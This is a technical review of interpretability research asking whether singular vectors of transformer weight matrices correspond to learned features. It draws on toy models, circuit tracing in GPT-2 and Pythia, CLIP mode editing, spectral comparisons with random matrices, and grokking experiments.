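The model adds an attention head to the standard toy model of superposition. In each input, every feature has a strength $f_i$, which is either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The model stores the input as a token $r = Wf$, where the columns $w_i$ of $W$ are the feature directions, and then reconstructs the strengths. The attention head compares a query token $r$ with several key tokens and gives each key $s$ the score $r^\top \Omega s$.

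The researchers decide what the head should attend to by choosing the numbers $T_{ij}$ in a target score,

$$\ell_{\text{target}}(r, s) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, f_i^{(r)} f_j^{(s)}.$$

If $T_{01} = 1$ and the other entries are zero, the head should attend when the query contains feature $w_0$ and the key contains feature $w_1$. The loss adds the reconstruction error to the cross-entropy between the head's attention and the target attention, so the model learns its features and its attention weights together. Franco and colleagues trained the model with AdamW for 10,000 to 80,000 steps.

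The first example has 20 features in ten dimensions. Without the head, the features form ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. With a head that attends to the pair $(w_0, w_1)$, $\Omega$ has one large singular value, whose left singular vector lies along $w_0$ and whose right singular vector lies along $w_1$. A larger model has 100 features in 50 dimensions, and its head has to attend to 20 pairs, with targets falling from 26 to 7. All 40 features in those pairs match singular vectors, and the singular values are in the same order as the targets.

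Alignment persisted when Franco and colleagues changed the number of features, the size of the head, the number of keys, the weight on the attention loss or the random seed. It also persisted when they used rotary position encoding, which many language models use to rotate queries and keys according to their positions. It failed when each feature was present in less than about 4% of tokens, because the chosen pairs then occurred too rarely for the head to learn them.

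### The best weights for a single pair

Let the features in query tokens be unit vectors $x_i$ and those in key tokens unit vectors $y_i$. The feature covariance

$$\Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

measures how much the features, taken together, point in each direction, and $\Sigma_Y$ does the same for the keys. If the head should attend only to the pair $(x_1, y_1)$, the theorem gives the weights that minimise the attention loss as

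$$\Omega^\star = \alpha\,\big(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\big)^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. This matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to the two features multiplied by the inverse covariances.

The formula comes from requiring a score of 1 on the chosen pair and 0 on every other pair. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the features, this means $X^\top \Omega\, Y = e_1 e_1^\top$, where $e_1$ has a 1 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $X$ on the left and $Y^\top$ on the right gives $\Sigma_X \Omega\, \Sigma_Y = x_1 y_1^\top$, which has the solution above. When there are more features than dimensions, generally no matrix can meet all the targets, and the formula gives the least-squares fit.

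The proof uses this compromise as a teacher and shows that a head trained to imitate the teacher's attention must recover it. The cross-entropy reaches its minimum only if the head gives every key the same proportion of attention as the teacher does. The proportions agree only if all the scores differ from the teacher's by the same constant, which cancels when one compares two keys:

$$r^\top(\Omega - \Omega^\star)(s_j - s_1) = 0.$$

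This has to hold for all inputs, and the tokens vary in every direction, so $\Omega = \Omega^\star$.

The rank-one form therefore comes from the chosen target, not from a low-rank bias of training. The theorem's contribution is to show how the covariance affects the singular vectors. It describes only the minimum of the loss, not how AdamW reaches it.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose the query tokens contain only two features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (1/2, \sqrt3/2)$, which are 60 degrees apart. Then

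$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.43 \\ 0.43 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.58 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left singular vector lies 30 degrees from $x_1$ (a cosine similarity of 0.87) and is perpendicular to $x_2$, so a head that reads along it responds to the first feature but not the second. It is the best direction for detecting $x_1$, but the model represents $x_1$ along a different direction. Multiplying the singular vector by $\Sigma_X$ gives $(1, 0)$ again, so an analyst who knows the covariance can recover the feature.

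Now add a third feature, $x_3 = (-1/2, \sqrt3/2)$. The covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the singular vector lies exactly along $x_1$. The features overlap as much as before, and the head now responds to $x_2$ and $x_3$ at half strength, one positively and one negatively. For a single pair, exact alignment therefore doesn't require orthogonal features. It is guaranteed when the features are spread evenly, so that the covariance is a multiple of the identity.

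Someone analyzing a real model would not know $\Sigma_X$. In the theorem's setting, where features occur independently and equally often, the covariance of the tokens is proportional to $\Sigma_X$, so they could use that instead.

### Uneven features

Franco and colleagues measure unevenness by writing the covariance of $N$ features in $D$ dimensions as $\tfrac{N}{D}(I + E)$ and taking the largest singular value of $E$. They prove that the singular vectors approximately align with the features when this value is small. If it is 0.05 for both queries and keys, the singular vectors lie within about 15 degrees of the features. Above roughly 0.11, the bound allows any angle.

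Real models are far outside that range. Franco and colleagues found values between 10 and 55 in the layers of GPT-2 small, using the directions in sparse autoencoder dictionaries as stand-ins for features. A value of 50 means the features point along one direction 51 times as much as they would if evenly spread.

They therefore tested such values experimentally. They fixed 20 features in ten dimensions, stretched them along a random direction, and trained only the head, which had to attend to four pairs. The mean cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even near the top of GPT-2's range. Multiplying the singular vectors by the covariance, as in the example above, raised the similarity considerably.

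These figures are less impressive than they look. Each feature's score is its best match among ten singular vectors, and ten random perpendicular vectors in ten dimensions would already score about 0.6. Several features may also match the same singular vector, especially under strong stretching, which makes the features point in similar directions. At a value of 50, a typical feature has a similarity of 0.92 with the stretched direction, so one singular vector along that direction would match most of the features well. The correction has the same weakness, because multiplying by the covariance turns almost any vector towards the stretched direction. After the correction, a singular vector pointing in a typical random direction would score about 0.92.

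### How features make room for one another

With several pairs, an even spread is not enough, because two equally strong features 60 degrees apart would again give singular vectors along their sum and difference. In the toy model, training removes this problem by moving the features. In the first example, $w_0$ and $w_1$ became orthogonal to all the others, leaving 18 features to share eight dimensions. The features of interest in the larger model moved apart from the others in the same way.

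Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which is higher when features interfere. They proved a version of the claim for two features on each side, with the head held fixed and the first pair already aligned. If the second key feature can be orthogonal to the first without making attention worse, it is orthogonal in the best solution. The proof adds a direct penalty on overlap to the loss, so it shows that the explanation is consistent, but not how training reaches that solution.

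In a run with four pairs, the pair with the largest target aligned first, when its left singular vector moved onto $w_0$ at around step 1,500. The second left singular vector kept turning until around step 4,000, and then feature $w_1$ abruptly shifted to a new position. The other pairs followed in descending order of target. Linear networks trained by gradient flow from small initial weights also learn their strongest modes first, although this run used AdamW.

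The toy model was trained with AdamW, and it shows that an optimizer of this family can produce alignment, even though Adam's query-key products can depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the hidden units. That dependence arises when many products fit the data. In the theorem's setting only one product minimises the loss, and any optimizer that converges will reach it, so the experiment is not a hard test for Adam.

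A language model also has many heads reading the same residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with up to 64 modes each, for a total of up to 9,216 modes in a space of 768 dimensions. Only the features that a given head uses need to be nearly orthogonal to each other, but an arrangement that works for one head may not work for another. Franco and colleagues do not settle how the heads of a real model divide up the features.

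### More pairs than the head has dimensions

A head of internal size $H$ has at most $H$ modes. When Franco and colleagues gave a head of size 5 between five and ten pairs to detect, the pairs with the largest targets still had their own modes, and the rest shared the weakest one. The head can't distinguish the pairs that share a mode, so it may match a query feature from one with a key feature from another. A head of size 10 behaved the same way. An analyst could still trust most of the singular vectors in such a head, but not those of the weakest mode.

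A second toy model gave less orderly results. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained a head to find the one token among 16 that matched a query in two hidden variables, each with several independent coordinates. The head compared each coordinate separately when it had enough dimensions for all of them. With too few dimensions, coordinates of both variables interacted with one another throughout the head. All the coordinates mattered equally in this task, so there was no least important group to push into a single weak mode. This may explain why the results differed from those of the first toy model.

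Lee and colleagues average the product of queries and keys when one variable matches and again when it doesn't, then apply an SVD to the difference between the two averages rather than to the weights. If the head had enough dimensions, this gave the right number of dimensions for each variable. Exchanging two keys' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one key to the other, while exchanging coordinates in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. The method finds a whole subspace for each variable, but someone has to define the variable first.

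### A testable consequence

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Franco and colleagues tested the match between modes and features indirectly. A head's score for a pair of tokens is a sum with one term for each mode. If the modes match features, and the pair contains only a few features that the head responds to, then only a few terms should be large. They call this pattern sparse attention decomposition.

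The prediction needs one adjustment, because adding the same number to every key's score doesn't change attention. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) use relative attention to find the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. Relative attention is the score of one key minus the average score of the others. It is a sum over the same modes, and it is positive whenever the key receives more than an equal share of the attention.

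If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the modes' contributions to relative attention, their sparsity is

$$S = \frac{\big(\tfrac1n \sum_k |c_k|\big)^2}{\tfrac1n \sum_k c_k^2}.$$

$S$ equals 1 when all $n$ contributions have the same size and $1/n$ when only one is nonzero, so a lower $S$ means a sparser decomposition. In the toy model, $S$ fell during training for token pairs that contained features of interest, and it fell further when they contained one pair of these features than when they contained two. For tokens without those features, the decomposition stayed much less sparse.

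### Pythia and the rotation control

For their main test on a language model, Franco and colleagues used Pythia-160M, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They gave it one prompt, in which Simon and Andrew are at work and Simon gives a basketball to someone. The model should name Andrew as the recipient, a task researchers call indirect object identification. Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved, and Franco and colleagues examined 12 of them on one token pair each.

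By the end of training, one to four of each head's 64 modes were typically enough to account for the relative attention. This is less striking than it sounds, because the count adds up the largest positive contributions until they reach the total and ignores the negative ones that cancel the rest. For example, contributions of 3, 2, −2 and −2 total 1, so the count is one because the 3 alone exceeds the total. Even if the 64 contributions were independent, random and centred on zero, the largest three or so would typically be enough to reach their total when it was positive.

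The measure $S$ is better evidence because it treats positive and negative contributions alike. Its average over the heads fell during training much as it had in the toy model, though some heads did not become very sparse.

As a control, Franco and colleagues then rotated each head's singular vectors at random but kept its singular values. The fall in $S$ disappeared, so the sparsity depends on the directions of the singular vectors and can't be caused by a few dominant singular values.

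In Pythia, the largest contributions often came from modes with some of the smallest singular values, although singular values had ranked the pairs correctly in the toy model. The Pythia test therefore supports the claim about directions but is evidence against ranking modes by singular value.

### What else could make the decomposition sparse?

The simplicity might come from language itself rather than from the weights, as Lee (2026) concludes in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*. In five language models, Lee compared the singular values of each head's query-key product with those of the table of scores the head computes for a 256-token passage, after subtracting each row's average. For a typical head, reaching 90% of the sum of squared singular values took 38 to 75 singular values for the weights, depending on the model, but only 2 to 11 for the scores.

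However, simple data alone would not produce the result in Pythia. Even if all the tokens in a passage lay along one line, randomly oriented singular vectors would spread that line over all 64 modes. A few modes can dominate only if the singular vectors line up with something in the tokens. Lee's flat spectra raise a different concern, because when singular values are this close together, a small change in the weights can rotate the individual singular vectors a long way.

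The modes may also line up with something other than single features. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors could follow directions that many features share, because real features are so unevenly spread. Modes can also mix features that occur together. Suppose a head detects two equally strong pairs, each made of a query feature and a key feature. The two query features are 60 degrees apart, and the two key features are perpendicular. If both pairs are always present in equal amounts, the query lies along the sum of the query features, and the key lies along the sum of the key features. One mode then supplies the entire score, so the decomposition is as sparse as possible, but that mode's singular vectors match neither pair. A sparse decomposition therefore doesn't show that singular vectors align with features, even though alignment does produce sparsity under the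 right conditions.

### Tracing circuits through singular vectors

Sparse attention decomposition came from work on circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied GPT-2 small on 256 prompts for the same naming task. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a store and John hands somebody a drink, so the model should answer "Mary". Whenever a head placed more than half its attention on one token, they set aside the largest group of modes whose contributions added up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer modes remained, and often only two or three. The numbers were similarly small for unrelated text.

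The number of modes a head used depended on its task. A head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on one. A head that helps suppress the repeated name used about six, which were the same on most prompts. A head that detects duplicate tokens used a broad range, as one would expect if it has to compare two tokens in full. That task does not reduce to a few features, so there is no reason to expect the head's singular vectors to match any.

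Heads that were not attending to a token also relied on a small, consistent set of modes, but a different one. Franco and Crovella suggest that a head's output depends on a balance between a few strongly positive and a few strongly negative contributions. The toy model in the later paper lacks this balance because none of its targets is negative.

To trace a circuit, they projected the outputs of earlier heads onto the chosen singular vectors and kept the largest contributions. Removing one of these signals usually made GPT-2 worse at naming the right person, and strengthening it usually helped, even though the cosine similarity between the activations before and after was generally above 0.999. There were exceptions, including signals whose removal lowered the attention score but improved the answer. So GPT-2 uses much of what it writes along these directions, although each test removed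 a signal from a group of modes at once.

Some signals carry no content. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, report control signals that make heads concentrate their attention on one uninformative token, a pattern known as an attention sink. An analyst would find no concept behind a mode that corresponds to such a signal.

A later version of the method comes closer to testing single vectors. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) split every component's output along each singular vector separately, then removed the most influential pieces until the head stopped attending to the token. Most of the resulting signals used only one singular vector. A language model described each signal based on the texts that activated it most. In a separate test, the description fitted those texts better than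 random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

All the signals came from prompts for the same naming task, and the test requires only that a description do better than chance. The descriptions' median accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features in earlier work. That comparison does not show whether singular directions are easier to describe than randomly rotated ones.

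Some of the descriptions also differ from the concepts an analyst might expect. One GPT-2 head copies the right name to the output. When that name comes second in the opening pair of names, the head finds it through a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the name comes first, the head relies on different signals, whose descriptions refer to repeated or mirrored structure.

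## What do tests on trained transformers show?

Franco and colleagues compared singular vectors with randomly rotated ones, but only on a single prompt. Other studies of trained transformers are broader, but few include such a control. Some test whether people can recognize a concept in a singular vector. Others test whether a matrix's spectrum differs from a random matrix's, or whether altering a mode changes the model's output. A mode can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, one mode in GPT-2 has a large singular value and an obvious link to words for women, but it barely helps the model choose between "he" and "she".

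### Reading singular vectors as words

A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which turns the last residual-stream vector into a score for every token. Researchers can multiply a singular vector by the same matrix and see which tokens score highest. Early experiments in 2022 applied this method to the output-value products and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 models. In the later layers, most of the leading singular vectors gave recognizable groups of words, such as words about fire. Early layers gave far fewer clear groups.

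Those experiments used random matrices as a control, and the singular vectors of these matrices gave no recognizable groups. This makes it unlikely that the unembedding matrix gives every direction an apparent meaning. But the control doesn't compare singular vectors with other directions in the same trained matrix. If all of an attention head's output directions promote weather words, a randomly rotated set of those directions would also produce weather words.

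The sign of a singular vector also makes it hard to interpret, because reversing both vectors of a mode leaves the matrix unchanged. In one GPT-2 head, words about fire scored highest along one direction and words about ice scored lowest. A single mode can therefore carry two features, each active at different times.

The word lists are also a poor guide to what a direction does in early layers. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model with 26 layers. They split each matrix into blocks of columns and applied an SVD to each block. They then added the output directions from the SVD to the residual stream and compared the actual change in token scores with the change predicted from the unembedding matrix. For the feed-forward output matrices, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.91 in the last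 layer, but between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six. Later layers transform what an early layer adds to the residual stream, so the words listed for an early direction may have little to do with its final effect.

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply SVD to the feed-forward layers of the GPT-2 family. They treat one singular vector of a mode as a detector of input patterns and pair it with a vector that determines the effect on the output. They then measure how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction. They present fidelity to the original weights as an advantage over trained dictionaries, which only approximate the model. However, this advantage is not specific to singular vectors. For any orthonormal basis $q_1, \dots, q_n$ of the input space,

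$$W = \sum_{i=1}^n (W q_i)\, q_i^\top,$$

so a randomly chosen basis also splits the matrix into exact contributions. The case for singular vectors has to rest on what their contributions do.

### Concepts in CLIP's attention heads

CLIP places images and text in one space, so researchers can compare its singular vectors with whole phrases. Gentile and colleagues describe each vector with a short list of phrases, chosen from a pool of 1.35 million concepts. Their algorithm adds one phrase at a time, favouring phrases that match the part of the vector not yet explained and phrases similar to those already on the list. A language model then rates each list from 1 to 5 for coherence. A good rating is partly a result of the algorithm's preference for similar phrases.

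The decomposition needs no images, but the comparison with phrases uses some data. Gentile and colleagues subtract an average image vector, computed from a large collection of captioned pictures, to correct for a systematic gap between image and text vectors.

Their editing experiments are more informative than the ratings. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which the background can mislead a classifier, for example by showing a land bird over water. A language model read the phrase lists and picked out the singular vectors that concerned backgrounds or locations. Gentile and colleagues set the singular values of those modes to zero, without any retraining:

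| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Delete the same number of modes at random | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Delete whole heads chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Delete modes labelled as background | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that the labels contain information about what the modes do. But deleting whole heads gave 20.1 of the 22.7 points gained on the worst group. Most of the benefit could therefore come from finding the right heads, and a rotated set of directions within those heads might have worked nearly as well.

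Other edits had smaller effects. When Gentile and colleagues strengthened modes related to a classification task and weakened the rest, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets, while random scaling lowered it slightly. Suppressing modes linked to unsafe content raised the share of unsafe text queries that retrieved the matching safe image only from 29.3% to 29.5%.

### How much of a layer's output do they carry?

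Manvi and Tajreen also compared singular vectors with random directions on 16,384 tokens of text. For each singular vector, they measured the average share of the output's squared length that lies along it, then subtracted the share along a random direction. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, a random direction would have a share of about 0.0004.

In layer 18, the leading singular vectors of the whole attention-output matrix scored 0.102 on average. With the default settings, this average covers eight perpendicular vectors, so together they carry about 80% of the output. For the feed-forward output matrix in the same layer, the average was 0.016 over 36 vectors, or almost 60% in total. The leading output directions therefore carry far more of the output than random ones would. However, the measure does not subtract the layer's average output, so a constant signal could account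 for part of this.

The vectors from separate column blocks scored higher, at 0.383 and 0.172. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD summarises these matrices poorly. Their comparison can't establish this, because eight perpendicular directions can't average more than $1/8 = 0.125$. The block vectors can exceed that limit only if they overlap, so a set of vectors can score higher by repeating much the same direction.

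### Comparing a spectrum with chance

Evidence of a different kind comes from comparing a matrix's singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur band of a random matrix. For an $m \times n$ matrix with $m \le n$ and entries of standard deviation $s$, the density inside the band is

$$P(\nu) = \frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+^2 - \nu^2)(\nu^2 - \nu_-^2)}}{\pi\, m s^2\, \nu}, \qquad \nu_\pm = s(\sqrt n \pm \sqrt m),$$

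where $\nu_-$ and $\nu_+$ are the edges of the band. For a 768×3,072 matrix, the size of Bert's feed-forward matrices, with $s = 0.02$, the band runs from 0.55 to 1.66. Singular values well below 0.55 are then as unlikely by chance as values well above 1.66. For a square 768×768 matrix the band runs from 0 to 1.11, so no singular value can fall below it.

Staats and colleagues compared this law with the spectra of Bert, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, setting $s$ from each matrix's variance. Some feed-forward matrices had singular values both above and below the band. In Bert, they found that the singular vectors overlapped strongly with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance at both ends of the spectrum, and much less inside the band.

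Saved checkpoints of Pythia show that, in one block, the singular vectors with the largest singular values already overlapped with the covariance eigenvectors after the first 1,000 updates. This held for every type of matrix examined, though in the attention-output matrix the early overlap later faded. In the feed-forward matrices, the vectors with small singular values began to overlap only later in training.

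These comparisons are good evidence that training shaped particular modes, but a matrix whose spectrum lies inside the band may still have learned something, because training could rotate all the singular vectors of a random matrix without changing its singular values. A value outside the band also doesn't necessarily correspond to a feature, since label noise gave clearly ranked singular values to a network that only had to copy its input.

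### Deleting parts of the spectrum

Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values in Pythia's feed-forward matrices did more damage than deleting tenths from the middle. This is less strange than it seems, because in the random 768×3,072 matrix above, the smallest singular value is still a third of the largest, so deleting it is not a negligible change. The activations may also vary more along the input directions of the smallest singular values, which would increase their contribution.

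The overlap with the covariance eigenvectors fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the overlap is the best match among all the eigenvectors, including those along which the activations hardly vary.

Staats and colleagues also tested when small singular values matter, by fine-tuning BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the normal variation between runs, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on the small singular values. The difference may also have arisen because fine-tuning repaired the earlier damage, since the model could adjust its remaining weights only when the deletion came first.

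A smaller experiment of theirs shows why damage from a deletion is not evidence that the deleted part was learned. They trained two fully connected image classifiers, one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The ordinary network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of their sum was gone. The ordinary network still reached about 50% accuracy, while the frozen one fell to chance. The deleted modes in the frozen layers contained nothing learned, but the later layers had adapted to them.

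The same caution applies to Yunis's pruning tests, in which models performed nearly as well with only the larger half of their singular values. These tests do not conflict with the result for Pythia, because the smallest tenth of the singular values can matter more than the middle tenths and still matter much less than the largest.

### Changing single modes in GPT-2

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for the modes that GPT-2 small needs for particular tasks. They decomposed the query-key and output-value products of every head and both matrices of every feed-forward layer, after including the bias terms. Each mode received a mask $m$ between 0 and 1. In the output-value and feed-forward matrices, a mode with mask $m$ acts on

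$$m\,x + (1 - m)\,x_{\text{altered}},$$

where $x$ comes from the original prompt and $x_{\text{altered}}$ from a similar prompt with a different answer. In the query-key products, the mask only weakens the mode. Training adjusted the masks to keep the model's predictions unchanged while making as many masks as possible small.

In naming the person who receives something, about 9% of the modes kept masks above 0.01, and accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model. In choosing between "he" and "she", 3% of the modes gave 75% accuracy, compared with 77% for the full model. The masks identify the modes that carry the difference between two prompts. The results don't show that the model could run on so few modes, because most of the others still received activity from the altered prompt.

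Ahmad and colleagues state that their selection preserves the model's predictions much better than the largest modes or a random baseline, but their main results table doesn't include those comparisons. The most useful control would be to train masks on randomly rotated directions, since training can search for a good subset in any basis.

The pronoun task is the clearest evidence against ranking modes by size. A mode in the last layer has a singular value of 22.07, and its output direction favours "herself", "her" and "She". It adds about 16.7 along that direction for prompts about a man and 17.1 for prompts about a woman, so it hardly distinguishes them. A mode in the previous layer has a singular value of only 9.15, but its contribution changes from −2.5 to 6.0. Training set the mask near zero for the larger mode and to 1 for the smaller one. GPT-2 may still depend on the larger mode's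 nearly constant contribution, which the mask would not show.

To test whether such modes control the answer, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activity of all the gender-related modes with its average for the other gender. They also repeated the test with the change amplified:

| Size of the change | "He" answers that became "she" | "She" answers that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 83.5% | 4.7% |
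| 2 times | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 times | 100% | 100% |

The natural-size change is the best evidence of what the model does. Before the edit, the correct pronoun outscored the other by an average of 2.53 for prompts about men and 2.84 for prompts about women. If these modes alone determined the difference, swapping their activity would turn 2.53 into about −2.84. It became −1.10, roughly two-thirds of the way. For prompts about women, the swap moved the difference only about a third of the way. So these modes affect the answer, but other parts of the model do too.

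The amplified changes are weaker evidence. Ahmad and colleagues added them to the residual stream just before the model converts it into token scores. A large enough change along a direction that raises the score of "she" will make the model produce "she", whether or not it normally uses that direction.

One function can also involve several modes. In a task where GPT-2 has to complete a year so that it is later than a given year, Ahmad and colleagues examined a head that attends to the given year. Five modes had masks of 1, and each gave that year the highest score in 73% to 100% of prompts. A sixth did so in 91% of prompts, but its mask was close to zero. The five modes may detect different properties of the year, or the SVD may have divided one feature among them. Their similar behaviour makes it hard to treat each one as a separate feature.

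### Keeping only the leading directions

Researchers can compare the leading singular vectors with known features on small tasks. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97. They reduced one weight matrix at a time to its leading modes and counted how many modes were needed to keep 99% of the test accuracy. The token embedding needed about 8 of 97, and the matrix leading into the feed-forward layer needed 13 of 128. Random subspaces of the same size kept at most 12.5% of the accuracy.

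The number of leading singular vectors in the embedding matches the known solution. These transformers represent numbers with about four frequencies, and each frequency needs a sine and a cosine direction, for a total of about eight. This match is strong evidence that the subspace spanned by the leading singular vectors reflects what the network learned, but not that the individual vectors do.

Mehendale and Chopra ran the same test on a network with two weight matrices and no attention. At the end of training, its first layer needed about 89 of 128 directions. Keeping only those directions preserved at least 99.26% of the test accuracy, while random subspaces of the same size preserved 22.7%. But the random subspaces also remove more of the weight. A random 89 of 128 dimensions keeps about 70% of the squared weight on average, and a random 13 keeps about 10%. The leading directions keep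 the largest possible share, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of which directions are kept from the effect of how much weight is kept.

Testing only accuracy can also understate how many directions a network uses. In the network without attention, the number of directions needed to preserve accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 soon after the network learned to generalise. Meanwhile, the correct answer's typical lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew more than fourfold, so the outputs could change further before any answer became wrong. When Mehendale and Chopra instead required the outputs to stay within 10% of their original values, the network needed about 122 directions both before and after the drop. The transformers met this stricter test with only 8 to 13 directions per matrix.

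The transformers also show that low rank need not cause generalization, though the two often appear together. In 29 training runs, the effective rank of the matrix leading into the feed-forward layer fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. Mehendale and Chopra also ran 20 trials with the rank of the embedding limited to 8, 16, 24 or 32 from the start. Fifteen of them failed to generalize, whereas all five runs with a full-rank factored embedding succeeded.

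### Would another training run give the same vectors?

In the network without attention, training from different random seeds produced different singular vectors. The subspaces spanned by the first layer's top 60 directions overlapped no more between seeds than random subspaces do, whereas one might expect more overlap if the vectors reflected the task. The networks had still learned closely related representations. After Mehendale and Chopra rotated one network's hidden activity to match another's, the second network's output layer decoded it with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 1.0% without the rotation.

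Many frequencies work equally well for modular addition, and networks trained from different seeds emphasised different ones. A singular vector can therefore describe one network correctly without being a feature that every network learns. Agreement between networks can be much better when the data favour particular directions, as Pearce and colleagues found when they compared the eigenvectors of digit classifiers.

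The optimizer can also change the spectrum of a network that has already solved its task. Mehendale and Chopra took networks without attention at step 20,000, when their test accuracy was 100%, and continued to step 100,000 with different values of AdamW's small constant $\varepsilon$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Effective rank of the first layer | Directions needed for 99% of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
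| $10^{-6}$ | 117.8 | 65 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 114.8 | 70 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 104.8 | 89 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 94.7 | 98 |

Late in training, the gradients were so small that $\varepsilon$ largely determined the step size, and bigger steps let the leading modes grow. The effective rank fell while the number of directions the network needed rose, so the spectrum alone would have wrongly suggested that the solution was becoming more compact. Weight decay had the unusual effect of preventing most of the fall in effective rank, because it held back the leading modes. In networks trained from the start without decay, effective rank fell by 14.9% late in training, compared with only 0.5% with a decay of 0.1.

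There is much less evidence for large transformers. Gentile and colleagues found that CLIP's output singular vectors changed little when they fine-tuned it to recognise flowers, pets or birds. But fine-tuning starts from the existing vectors, so this doesn't test whether a new training run would produce them. Kobayashi and colleagues varied weight decay, as did Yunis, but they measured rank and the alignment between layers. Singh compared optimizers by the distance between whole matrices. None of these studies tests whether language models that differ only in seed, optimizer or weight decay have the same individual singular vectors.

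Such a test would first have to match the models' residual streams, because two models can represent the same feature along unrelated directions. Researchers could fit a rotation between the models' activations on one set of texts, then measure how well the singular vectors agree on other texts. They would also need to test randomly rotated vectors from the same matrices. If those agreed as well as the singular vectors did, the result would be evidence that the models share a subspace, but not that the individual singular vectors are meaningful.
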